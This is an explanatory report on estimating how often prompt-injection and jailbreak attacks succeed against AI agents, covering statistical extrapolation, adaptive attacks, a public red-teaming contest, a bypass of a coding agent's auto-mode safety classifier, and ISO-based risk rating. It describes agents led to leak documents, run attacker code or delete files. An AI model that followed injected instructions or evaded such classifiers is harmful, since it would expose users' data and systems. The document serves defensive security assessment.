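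They assume that each scenario has its own fixed chance of success, θ, and that attempts at it are independent. Across scenarios, θ follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1)·(1 − θ)^(β−1) and its mean is α/(α + β). (This α is not the success probability that Chouldechova and colleagues call α.) When α is well below 1, most scenarios are very hard to break and a few are easy. Because θ varies across scenarios, the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts has a beta-binomial distribution rather than a binomial one. The derivation takes four steps.

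1. All *N* attempts at a scenario fail with probability (1 − θ)^N.
2. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives the share of scenarios that survive *N* attempts: 1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]. Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.
3. As *N* grows, the second bracket approaches N^(−α). So ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α).
4. Writing this for a small test of *n* attempts and for the larger *N*, then dividing one by the other, cancels the remaining bracket: ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

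The fourth step gives the "anchored" form, which usually predicted best in Feng's tests. It starts from a rate that the team has measured, so an imperfect beta fit affects the prediction less. In this form, every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the surviving share of scenarios by 10^(−α).

The analyst estimates α and β by finding the values that make the observed counts most likely. For the firm's 40 scenarios, these are about 0.056 and 1.9. Starting from the 15% measured at 25 attempts, the formula predicts 21% at 100 attempts and 31% at 1,000. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the rate would have reached 95% by 100 attempts. The firm shouldn't rely heavily on the 31%, because it is based on six scenarios in which an attempt succeeded, and the standard error of α is about half of α.

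### How well SABER predicts

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attackers, two older models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two AI judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they ran every request 10,000 times to measure the real curve. They then drew 100 results per request and used them to predict ASR@1,000. The anchored form's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

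The comparison method missed by 12.04 points. It assumes that each request's observed success rate is the true rate, so it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed. In one combination, the real ASR@1,000 was 92.6%, while the comparison method predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%. SABER's predictions were more often too low than too high, which is the worse direction for a risk estimate. Its largest error was an underestimate of about six points.

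The experiments are also a reason to distrust rankings based on single attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes had a lower success rate than a trained attack generator at one attempt, but a higher one by 15 attempts.

SABER's assumptions matter more for the firm than its average error does. The beta distribution passed the researchers' statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations, and the failures tended to have too many requests with success rates near 0% or 100%. A beta distribution also gives every scenario some chance of success, so predicted success always climbs toward 100% with enough tries. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which some requests never succeed and the predicted rate levels off below 100%. If the firm's 34 clean scenarios really are impossible, its rate will stay at 15% however often the attacker repeats them. With only 25 tries per scenario, the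 firm can't distinguish that case from a slow climb to 31%.

The AI judge's mistakes also affect the results. The researchers count an attempt as successful when the judge does, and across 1,000 attempts per request, a false alarm rate of just 0.1% would cause 63% of unbreakable requests to be marked as broken. The experiment therefore shows that SABER can predict how many requests the judge will mark as broken after 1,000 attempts, which may differ from how many an attacker actually gets answered.

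Finally, the fitted values apply only to the attacker, model and set of requests tested. If an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts no longer come from the same distribution.

A red team with a fixed budget can still improve the estimate by testing more scenarios with fewer repeats of each. In simulations with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most stable α from about 1,000 requests with ten tries each. With the same spread between scenarios, the firm could have used its 1,000 attempts on 100 scenarios of ten tries, which would have narrowed the margin of error on its 3.0% estimate from 3.2 points to about 2.1. The drawback is that each scenario gets fewer tries, so the results must be extrapolated further to reach 20 emails.

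### Published rates by number of attempts

Anthropic has published attack success rates at several attempt counts, so readers can try the formula on real systems. In November 2025, the security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with its Agent Red Teaming benchmark. According to Anthropic, expert red teamers refined the attacks in a public arena, and Gray Swan kept a subset that worked on several models. The success rates were 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for 100.

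The surviving share fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37.0% at 100, which gives an α of about 0.25 and a predicted success rate of about 79% at 1,000 attempts. But two points aren't enough to test a curve with two unknowns, and the third point doesn't fit. A beta distribution that matches the rates at ten and 100 attempts implies a success rate of about 8% for a single attempt, but the observed rate was 4.7%.

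A cruder model fits the published rates better. It assumes that 7.5% of attempts succeed in 63% of the scenarios and none succeed in the rest. This gives rates of 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, almost exactly as published, and the rate at 1,000 attempts would still be 63%. Three published figures are too few to decide between 63% and 79%. An assessor who needs the rate at 1,000 attempts should give the range or ask for the results for each scenario.

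Opus 5 has far lower published rates, 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, but they come from a different test. Anthropic retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had reached or nearly reached the best possible score for several releases. The replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, covers the use of graphical interfaces, and concentrates on irreversible harm such as stolen or destroyed data. Because the model, scenarios and attacks all changed, it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the fall from 33.6% within ten attempts to 2.0% within 15 is due to the model.

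Comparisons within the new benchmark are more reliable. Opus 4.8, the previous model in the line, had rates of 0.5% and 5.5%. The most robust model from another company, Muse Spark, reached 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 3.1% to 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have safeguards, so the test setup doesn't obviously favor Anthropic's models. However, the attacks are fixed, so a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to new ones.

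Extrapolating from Opus 5's two figures to 100 attempts would be guesswork, because the formula is an approximation for large *N* and one of the figures is for a single attempt. But the success rate at 100 can't be below the 2.0% already reached at 15. If later attempts are of the same kind, it also can't exceed 1 − 0.98^(100/15), or 13%, because differences between scenarios can only slow its growth.

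A test can change while keeping its name, so its results may not be comparable over time. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 10.0% of coding tests within 200 attempts, and against Opus 5 in 33%, both with extended thinking. These figures do not show that Opus 5 is weaker, because for its test Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios against earlier models. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 5 against that trained attacker, which succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios.

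Small numbers of scenarios also limit what these rates can show about safeguards. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, VentureBeat reported rates of 78.6% by the 200th attempt without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. These equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and the Opus 5 card has 14 computer-use scenarios. If the earlier test was the same size, the whole apparent benefit is three scenarios. For Sonnet 4.5, an older model, the rate in Anthropic's computer-use test rose from 85.7% to 92.9% with safeguards on, which would be a difference of one scenario in 14 and is most likely chance.

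All of these rates also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives November 9 as the release date for both models, so a firm choosing a model in December can't assume that the July figures apply to it.

### When many successes are one attack

Scenarios can also be related, which would make even the wider interval too narrow. This is a particular problem with automated red teams, because rewarding each success favors reusing whatever worked last time.

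*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared two such programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working prompt injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the model to resist each collection and attacked them with three methods that neither program had used. The highest success rate for any of these methods was 47.5% against the copy trained on PISmith's collection and 27.5% against the other copy. The larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four combinations of model and training method tested. These results suggest that more successes don't necessarily mean more weaknesses found.

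Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that the comparison is between 19 of 40 tasks and 11 of 40, and that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. The Wilson intervals, 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%, overlap. The result is decent evidence that finding more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defense, but weak evidence that it makes the defense worse.

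Separate evidence supports the proposed explanation. He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each successful attack worked, grouped the descriptions into strategies, and had a model grade how well those strategies explained a set of unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.20 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. Both programs are encouraged to vary their wording, but they could do this by rephrasing the same trick. PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards new strategies instead and reached about 0.60. These scores depend on a model's judgement of what counts as the same strategy, so they are best read as a rough guide.

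Tava measured the narrowing more directly, using the distances between numerical representations of the attack texts. In three training runs, the variety of the attacks fell to between 61% and 63% of its starting level, while the attacker's first-attempt success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, so a check early in training would have missed the decline.

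A red team should report the number of distinct strategies that succeeded as well as the number of successful attempts, and treat scenarios that share a strategy as one cluster when it calculates an interval. The firm can do this by hand because only six of its emails worked. If the two emails that produced 22 of the 30 successes use the same trick, a filter for that trick could cut the measured rate from 3.0% to 0.8% without blocking any other strategy.

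## Allowing for attackers who adapt

In the invented firm's first test, the assistant's attack success rate was 3.0% per attempt, with an interval of about 0% to 6.2%. Suppose an outsider buys the same assistant, spends a week trying ideas on it, and sends the firm only the one email that works. That email might succeed 60% of the time, and the interval would still be correct, because it covers the error from testing 40 scenarios instead of every scenario of the same kind. The outsider's email isn't a random draw from scenarios of that kind, because the outsider chose it because it worked.

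The red team's rate estimates the average chance of success across attacks like the ones it wrote, while an attacker with time to prepare looks for a single attack that is likely to work. In the firm's tests, the average was 3.0%, but the most successful scenario worked in 14 of 25 tries, so someone who obtained the test log and copied that email could expect to succeed about half the time. Writing another 400 scenarios in the same style would narrow the interval around the average without making it any more relevant to this attacker.

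A tested ASR is therefore closer to a lower bound on a determined attacker's success rate than to an estimate of it. But it can be too high even for a lower bound if the red team had help that real attackers lack, such as being able to read the assistant's setup instructions, or if the judge counted failures as successes.

### Attacks built for one system

In a January 2025 experiment, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the effect of attackers adapting to a model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024, which is now long out of date. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent carries out ordinary tasks while some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The strongest of the benchmark's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI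 and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time.

The teams built the attacks on a random subset of the tasks in a simulated office and measured them on tasks they had held back, so the attacks behind the 81% were not fitted to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in the benchmark's three other settings (travel, banking and the messaging service Slack), which suggests that an attacker wouldn't need to know much about the victim's workplace. The 81% is the result for the best new attack, so it is a suitable figure for an attacker who develops several and keeps the best, but a poor one for attackers in general.

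Repetition had a smaller effect in the same work. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% within 25. Attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, but much less often got it to complete a long task that involved stealing files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. CAISI cautions against dismissing the second task because of its low success rate, since the harm would be so much greater. An attacker can also adapt by choosing which goal to pursue, and running a script could enable many other attacks.

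Defences, like models, can look strong because they have been tested only against older attacks that weren't designed to beat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their success rates were above 90% against most of the 12, although most had originally reported rates near zero. The paper shows that capable researchers with plenty of computing power could break these defences, but not how hard it would be for a criminal to do so.

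Adapting an attack no longer requires a human expert. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an AI model wrote jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful requests and sent them to three Anthropic models. A jailbreak counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, agreed that the response was harmful.

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
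|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| A search that rewrites the prompt in response to the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The two rows count attempts differently, so the 50-fold difference in success rate for Opus 4.8 overstates the search's advantage over the fixed disguises. Franco tried six disguises on each request and counted each as an attempt, but counted a whole search, with up to three rounds of rewriting, as one. The disguises succeeded 80 times. If each success came from a different request, the disguises broke 1.0% of the requests and the search broke 8.5%, which is still a large advantage, about eightfold.

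The persuasion row shows that a fixed attack can do almost as well as an adaptive one against one model and fail against another. Persuasion uses no feedback, yet it came within about a percentage point of the full search against Fable 5.1. It almost always failed against Fable 5. An attacker who only learns which method works on which model has already adapted, and a red team that tried only persuasion would have thought Fable 5 nearly immune. Fable 5 also seemed strong partly because it often gave no reply. It answered 56% of the prompts in the persuasion and search tests, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Among the prompts each model answered, the search succeeded at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

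Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three and the weakest on these tests (Anthropic has since released 5.2). Franco used a newer attacker model against it, which may explain part of the difference, and he defends the direction of the change but not its size. A firm can't assume that last quarter's rate will hold or improve after an upgrade.

### Finding an attack and using it again

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack AI agents across 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and broke every model, with success rates per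 attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

With so many attempts, the intervals are narrow. For agents that use software tools, the rate was 4.82%, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval is not very informative, because the attempts were not independent draws from a stable population of attacks. Participants learned as they went and reused what worked, and Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A contest with twice as many experts, or twice the prize money, could easily give a rate far outside that range.

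The rate per attempt also combines attempts to find an attack with uses of one that already works. When the researchers re-ran a selection of successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT models. So for Opus 4.5, about one attempt in 200 succeeded while people were searching, but an attack that had succeeded once had roughly an even chance or better of working again. An organisation that expects amateurs to experiment on its live system might use the rate per attempt, but one that expects somebody to arrive with a finished attack needs the re-run rate.

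Attacks that succeed against one model can also work on others. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws on the same data and recommends such contests because a fixed benchmark can't account for attackers who tailor their methods to each target.

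Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for all 13 models, so the participants showed no sign of running out of successful attacks. This is limited evidence that they would keep finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted a reworded copy of a known attack as another success. On Opus 4.5, the successes covered only 13 of 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents in a single exchange, which seems to contradict the claim that a tested rate is closer to a lower bound. Their reason is that participants could read the conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a stranger emailing a company knows neither. On the other hand, the contest counted every failed experiment, and a patient attacker would run those experiments in private.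 The attacks also had to work in one turn, with no chance to respond to the agent. An assessor who uses such a rate has to adjust it down for the participants' extra information and up for private practice, and the contest results don't show which adjustment is larger.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve these actions. In auto mode, a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, reviews them instead. Auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August 2026. The evidence about it includes a commissioned test in which no attacks succeeded and an outsider's attack that usually worked.

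Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the commissioned test, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each without showing them to Anthropic beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the attack success rate of 0.42% if all the attempts were independent, and 4.1% if only the scenarios were.

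The attacks were tuned to Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the reported results. They succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's rival agent with full access, and in 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review switched on. Against the newer Claude models, their average success rate was only 0.09%, even with permission checks bypassed. The test is therefore good evidence that these models resist attacks built for their predecessor. It shows very little about what auto mode adds, because auto mode had almost nothing left to block.

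The classifier did less well in a second test in the same announcement. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The miss rate fell to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic notes that the 7% applies to these deliberately malicious attacks, not to ordinary use.

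The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he outlined an attack through a malicious software package, which he had not tested, and wrote that he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it. Less than three weeks later, someone else published a tested attack of a different design.

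In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi) set out to see how the 0% result would hold up against an attack designed for this target. The user asked Opus 5 only to summarize a web page, but the attacker's code ended up running on the user's computer. Each step the agent took looked reasonable by itself. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a second version succeeded in three of five and four of five.

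| Test of Opus 5 in auto mode | Successes | 95% upper bound or interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, counting attempts | 0 of 720 | Up to 0.42% |
| Trajectory Labs, counting scenarios | 0 of 72 | Up to 4.1% |
| Rehberger, main version | 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| Rehberger, second version, first configuration | 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| Rehberger, second version, second configuration | 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |

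Five runs are enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference between the two tests, because even 23% is more than 50 times the 0.42% bound. They are too few to distinguish an attack that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time.

Both results can be true because they describe different quantities. Trajectory Labs estimated an average over a set of scenarios that did not include Rehberger's attack. Suppose the attack had been the 73rd scenario and had worked in six of its ten tries. The overall rate would have been 6 in 730, or 0.8%, which most readers would still have found reassuring. One breakable scenario in 73 would not be surprising either, given a bound of 4.1%. The average gives every scenario equal weight, but an attacker who knew about the 73rd would use only that one.

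In an update to his post *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison accepts a reader's point that the attack isn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions. The attacker arranged the environment so that a sensible action had a harmful effect. This is a fair defence of the 0% as a measurement of prompt injection, but it doesn't help a user whose computer is running someone else's code. A firm has to count this attack if it defines its scenario by the harmful outcome, but could leave it out if it defines the scenario as "prompt injection".

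Rehberger's result is also limited, because he chose the target and developed the attack until it worked. The success rates don't show how long that took or how many designs he abandoned. He called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. They prove that the route exists and works reliably enough to use, but they don't show how often real attackers will take it.

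Anthropic had already stated in its announcement that auto mode relies on classifiers and "does not eliminate risk", that the test did not include the safeguards built into its own browser extension, and that users should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its reply to Rehberger is public only in his paraphrase, which The Next Web quotes. According to that paraphrase, auto mode is there for convenience, and its classifier makes a best effort but is "not a security guarantee". Crosley says Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" instead of treating it as a vulnerability to fix. An early September release narrowed what auto mode approves on its own, but the release notes do not mention whether the changes would stop this attack.

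That reply is reasonable as a description of the product. It also means a firm can't enter "auto mode, 0% attack success" as a safeguard in a residual risk statement and expect the vendor to vouch for the figure. Rehberger recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it. Isolation limits what a successful attacker gains, so it remains useful against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

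Anthropic's case for auto mode rests partly on how badly people do the same job. This matters for the email firm because its manager could choose human confirmation. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a vendor replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The firm's staff might do better, since the testers weren't working on their own code and may have cared less, and staff might see far fewer requests. But the dangerous command wasn't disguised, and an attacker who knows that a person will check the outgoing message can make it look like routine business.

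### Measuring effort instead

When a success rate depends heavily on who is attacking and for how long, a red team can report effort: how many hours people with a stated level of skill and access needed to produce the first attack that met the success criterion. Where the main cost is computing or prizes, the amount of money spent works equally well. A risk owner can compare either measure with what the attacker stands to gain, but can't do so with a 3% success rate.

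The UK AI Security Institute uses this measure for universal jailbreaks, which work for nearly any harmful request. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its experts found one in every system they tested, but that finding them was taking longer. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, though 7 hours is still less than one working day. A success rate would not have shown this improvement, because the experts eventually broke both models. The comparison covers only two models and is a year old.

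Estimates of the time to first success are very uncertain when they are based on few successes. Suppose a team works for 40 hours and finds nothing. If successes arrive at a constant rate, with an average wait of *m* hours, the chance of finding nothing in 40 hours is e^(−40/*m*). This is 5% when *m* is about 13. The result therefore rules out average waits shorter than 13 hours at the usual 95% level, but it is compatible with an average of 14. The constant rate is also a crude assumption, since people get better at attacking a system as they learn about it.

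A curve of successes against effort is more informative than a single time. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, slightly more than half of the successful searches in Franco's study succeeded at the first step, and the third step added few. Franco concludes that an attacker gains little from further effort. That holds for this automated method, which stopped after three steps, but a human expert might not reach the same plateau. A red team that sees its curve flatten should bring in somebody with different ideas before deciding that there is little left to find. Developers can also use effort curves to help estimate the harm that a system adds, as some safety cases do.

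Prizes also provide evidence. In the Arena contest, $40,000 bought 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 each, although most were against weaker models. About 60 were against Opus 4.5, from 12,000 attempts. If nobody claims a bounty, nobody who knew about it had a working attack and was willing to sell it at that price. An unclaimed bounty is better evidence when the prize is large, the rules allow realistic attacks and skilled people have tried. It is weak evidence about attackers who expect to earn more than the prize by using the attack.

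All of these measures describe the effort of finding an attack for the first time. Once someone publishes it, the next attacker needs only the time to read and adapt it. The Arena's data show signs of this on a small scale, as successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked across many scenarios. An effort figure therefore needs a date, and assessors should assume that it falls steeply on the day a working attack becomes public. A red team's detailed findings also need protection, because a leaked report would give outsiders working attacks without the hours it took to find them.

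### Claims that a test can refute

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure.

Herley also concludes that new attacks can add to the list of defences people call necessary, but no evidence can remove a defence from it. For example, to refute the claim that an email assistant cannot be secure without a mail filter, someone would have to show that an assistant without one is secure, which nobody can do. The list therefore gets longer and more expensive, and there is no sound way to rank the defences on it.

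The argument applies to pessimists about AI security as well as optimists. One working attack refutes the claim that an assistant is secure, but no failed attack can refute the claim that a determined attacker will always get in, because anyone who believes it can blame the failure on a lack of determination. The view that every ASR is only a lower bound can become just as impossible to refute, and if no clean result ever counts in a system's favour, the risk owner has no reason to pay for the test.

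Stating a budget makes the claim testable. For example, 40 hours of testing could disprove the claim that "experienced testers with their own copy of the assistant will not get a confidential document out within 40 hours." If the testers fail, the claim gains some support, and it gains more when the testers are better. This only helps if the budget comes from the threat model. If an assessor first finds out how long the system can resist attack and then sets the budget just below that, testing can't disprove the claim.

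### The email assistant after 40 hours

The invented firm's red team now attacks the assistant the way a patient outsider would. Its testers work on a copy that holds invented documents, read how the assistant responds to each email, and rewrite the email accordingly. After 40 expert hours they have one that seems to work. They stop changing it and run it 20 more times, with the assistant free to send mail. A confidential document leaves in 12 of the 20 runs, a success rate of 60% with a Wilson interval of 39% to 78%. (These figures are also invented.)

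The fresh runs are necessary because the testers chose this email from many. Some of its successes during development were probably luck, and counting them would exaggerate the rate. Ideally, each fresh run also uses an employee task that the testers did not work with earlier, like the tasks CAISI held back.

The earlier 3.0% applies to emails written without feedback, and the new 60% to one email that experts refined against this assistant. The new result therefore doesn't correct the earlier one, and an average of the two would describe neither kind of attacker. An attacker with an email like the refined one would almost certainly succeed in a campaign of 20 emails. Even at the low end of 39%, the chance that at least one of three independent emails succeeds would be 77%. The emails might not be independent, since a mail filter that learns to recognize the first could block the rest, and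 an employee might raise the alarm. Without such an intervention, the likelihood of harm now depends mainly on how many attackers will have an attack like this.

The 40 hours alone are a poor guide to that number. If successes arrive at a constant rate, a single success after 40 hours is compatible with an average time of 11 to 1,580 hours. If the average were 11 hours, only one team in 40 would take as long as this one did, and if it were 1,580, only one in 40 would be as quick. A second team that didn't know about the first team's email would narrow the range and might find a different weakness.

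The difficulty of an attack also depends on whether the attacker can rehearse. The firm's scenario gives the attacker 20 emails, but that limit applies only to mail sent to the firm. If the assistant is a commercial product, an outsider can buy it and practise out of sight, as the red team did. If the firm had built it privately, the outsider would have to learn from 20 emails to a live target, usually without seeing the assistant's response, and the 40 hours would greatly understate the difficulty.

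For now, the assessors record both results with the conditions that give them meaning:

> Emails written without feedback extracted a confidential document in 3.0% of attempts. Expert testers with their own copy of the assistant needed 40 hours to develop an email that did so in 12 of 20 fresh runs (60%; 95% interval 39% to 78%). Anyone who obtains that email can use it without repeating the work.

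## Taking a finding through ISO risk management

The invented firm's two results, 3.0% for emails written without feedback and 60% for the refined email, are not enough for the manager to decide whether to release the assistant. ISO 31000, ISO's general standard for risk management, sets out the steps from a red-team finding to a decision. An organisation establishes its context and risk criteria, identifies the risk, analyses it, evaluates it against the criteria, treats it, decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and monitors the result.

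The current edition of ISO 31000 is the second, from 2018. ISO is preparing a third and closed comments on a committee draft in March 2026. ISO 31000 is guidance, worded with "should". Two related standards, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, contain requirements, worded with "shall", that an auditor can check a firm against.

### From a finding to a risk

Before the test, the firm should first review its legal duties, contracts, objectives and systems, which here include its confidentiality promises to clients and the folders the assistant can search. It then decides how much risk, and what type, it is willing to take. According to ISO (2018), the firm's risk criteria should take into account how it will measure likelihood and consequences, over what period, and how it will treat risks that occur together or in sequence. The firm can amend the criteria later,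 but it should set them at the start, because a manager who has already seen the 3.0% could pick a limit of 5% and declare the assistant acceptable.

Identification turns the finding into a risk. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), usually called ISO/IEC 27005, applies the ISO 31000 process to information security and has more precise terms for this step. A threat is a potential cause of an incident, here an outsider with a well-crafted email. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit, here the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in the mail it reads. The event is a document leaving the firm, and the consequence is whatever the firm or its clients lose. The red team found the vulnerability and showed that the event can happen, but did not study the consequence.

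A risk scenario joins these parts into a "sequence or combination of events leading from the initial cause to the unwanted consequence". The scenario the assessors wrote before testing ends when the document leaves, so they still have to add what could happen next, such as a competitor reading a merger plan or a client suing. ISO also says organisations should identify risks whose sources they don't control, which applies here because the firm can't retrain the model it is buying.

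Analysis covers likelihood, consequences, how well existing controls work and how confident the assessors are. Under ISO's guidance, assessors should document their assumptions, exclusions and differences of opinion and pass these on to the decision-maker. The analysis should include both success rates and note that the expert testers had their own copy of the assistant. If two assessors disagree about how many outsiders would spend 40 hours on an attack, they should tell the manager that too.

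ISO/IEC 27005 warns in its definition of a control that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". In the test of Claude Code's permission requests, only 13.6% of people refused a clearly dangerous command, so the firm shouldn't rate human confirmation of outgoing mail as a strong control before testing it.

ISO 31000 lists factors to consider in an analysis but gives no formula for combining them. An assessor can follow every step and still be unable to convert "60% of attempts" into the chance of a leak this year.

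In evaluation, the firm compares its analysis with its criteria. ISO lists five possible outcomes: do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse the risk more, keep the existing controls, or reconsider the objectives. The email firm could analyse the risk more by hiring a second red team. It could also reconsider its objectives by asking whether the assistant needs to send mail, since reading and summarizing may provide most of the benefit.

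### Rating the finding on a matrix

The usual instrument for this comparison is a likelihood-by-impact matrix, a grid with one scale on each side. Suppose the firm uses five levels of each. Its likelihood levels describe the chance that a scenario happens at least once in a year: below 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50%, 50% to 90%, and above 90%. The assessors put a leaked confidential document at impact level 4, "major". The score is likelihood level times impact level. A score up to 5 is low, 6 to 14 is medium, and 15 or more is high. The risk owner may accept a medium risk but has to reduce a high one before release. (The scales and the rule are invented.)

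The quickest way to fill in the grid is to enter the attack success rate as the likelihood, which assumes exactly one attack email a year. The last two rows of the table instead assume one 20-email campaign a year and use success rates calculated from the firm's first test.

| Evidence | Chance in a year | Likelihood level | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails written without feedback, one attempt | 3% | 2 | 8 | Medium |
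| The refined email, one attempt | 60% | 4 | 16 | High |
| Without feedback, one scenario repeated 20 times | 14% | 3 | 12 | Medium |
| Without feedback, 20 emails with scenarios chosen at random | 46% | 3 | 12 | Medium |

The first two rows describe the same assistant with the same safeguards and the same harm. Using the 60% rate instead of the 3% rate as evidence doubles the score and turns a risk that the manager may accept into one that needs treatment. An assessor who reported only the 3% rate could get the assistant approved without stating anything false.

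The grid also doesn't show how uncertain the second result is. Its 95% interval runs from 39% to 78%, which covers parts of levels 3 and 4, so the rating could be medium or high. And every row depends on the assumed number of attacks, for which the red team has no evidence. Three independent tries with the refined email would raise the chance to 94% and the score to 20.

### Cox's objections

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that matrices can rank risks in the wrong order. In one example, probability and consequence each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5, forming a two-by-two grid. The true size of a risk is probability times consequence. The matrix rates a risk high if both values are in the upper half, low if both are in the lower half, and medium otherwise.

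Suppose that the more probable hazards do less damage, so that probability always equals 0.75 minus consequence. A hazard with probability 0.65 and consequence 0.10 gets a medium rating, and its true size is 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 for both gets a low rating, but its true size is 0.141, more than twice as large. Along that line, every hazard with a medium rating has a true size below 0.125, and every hazard with a low rating has a true size of at least 0.125. Someone who dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than someone who tossed a coin. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Security risks often have this pattern, with many small incidents and a few very damaging ones.

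The same thing can happen on the firm's grid. Suppose each impact level covers a tenfold range of losses. A risk with a 9% chance and a loss near the top of level 4 scores 8, while a risk with an 11% chance and a loss near the bottom of level 3 scores 9. The first risk's loss could be 80 times the second's, which would make its expected loss about 65 times as large despite its lower score.

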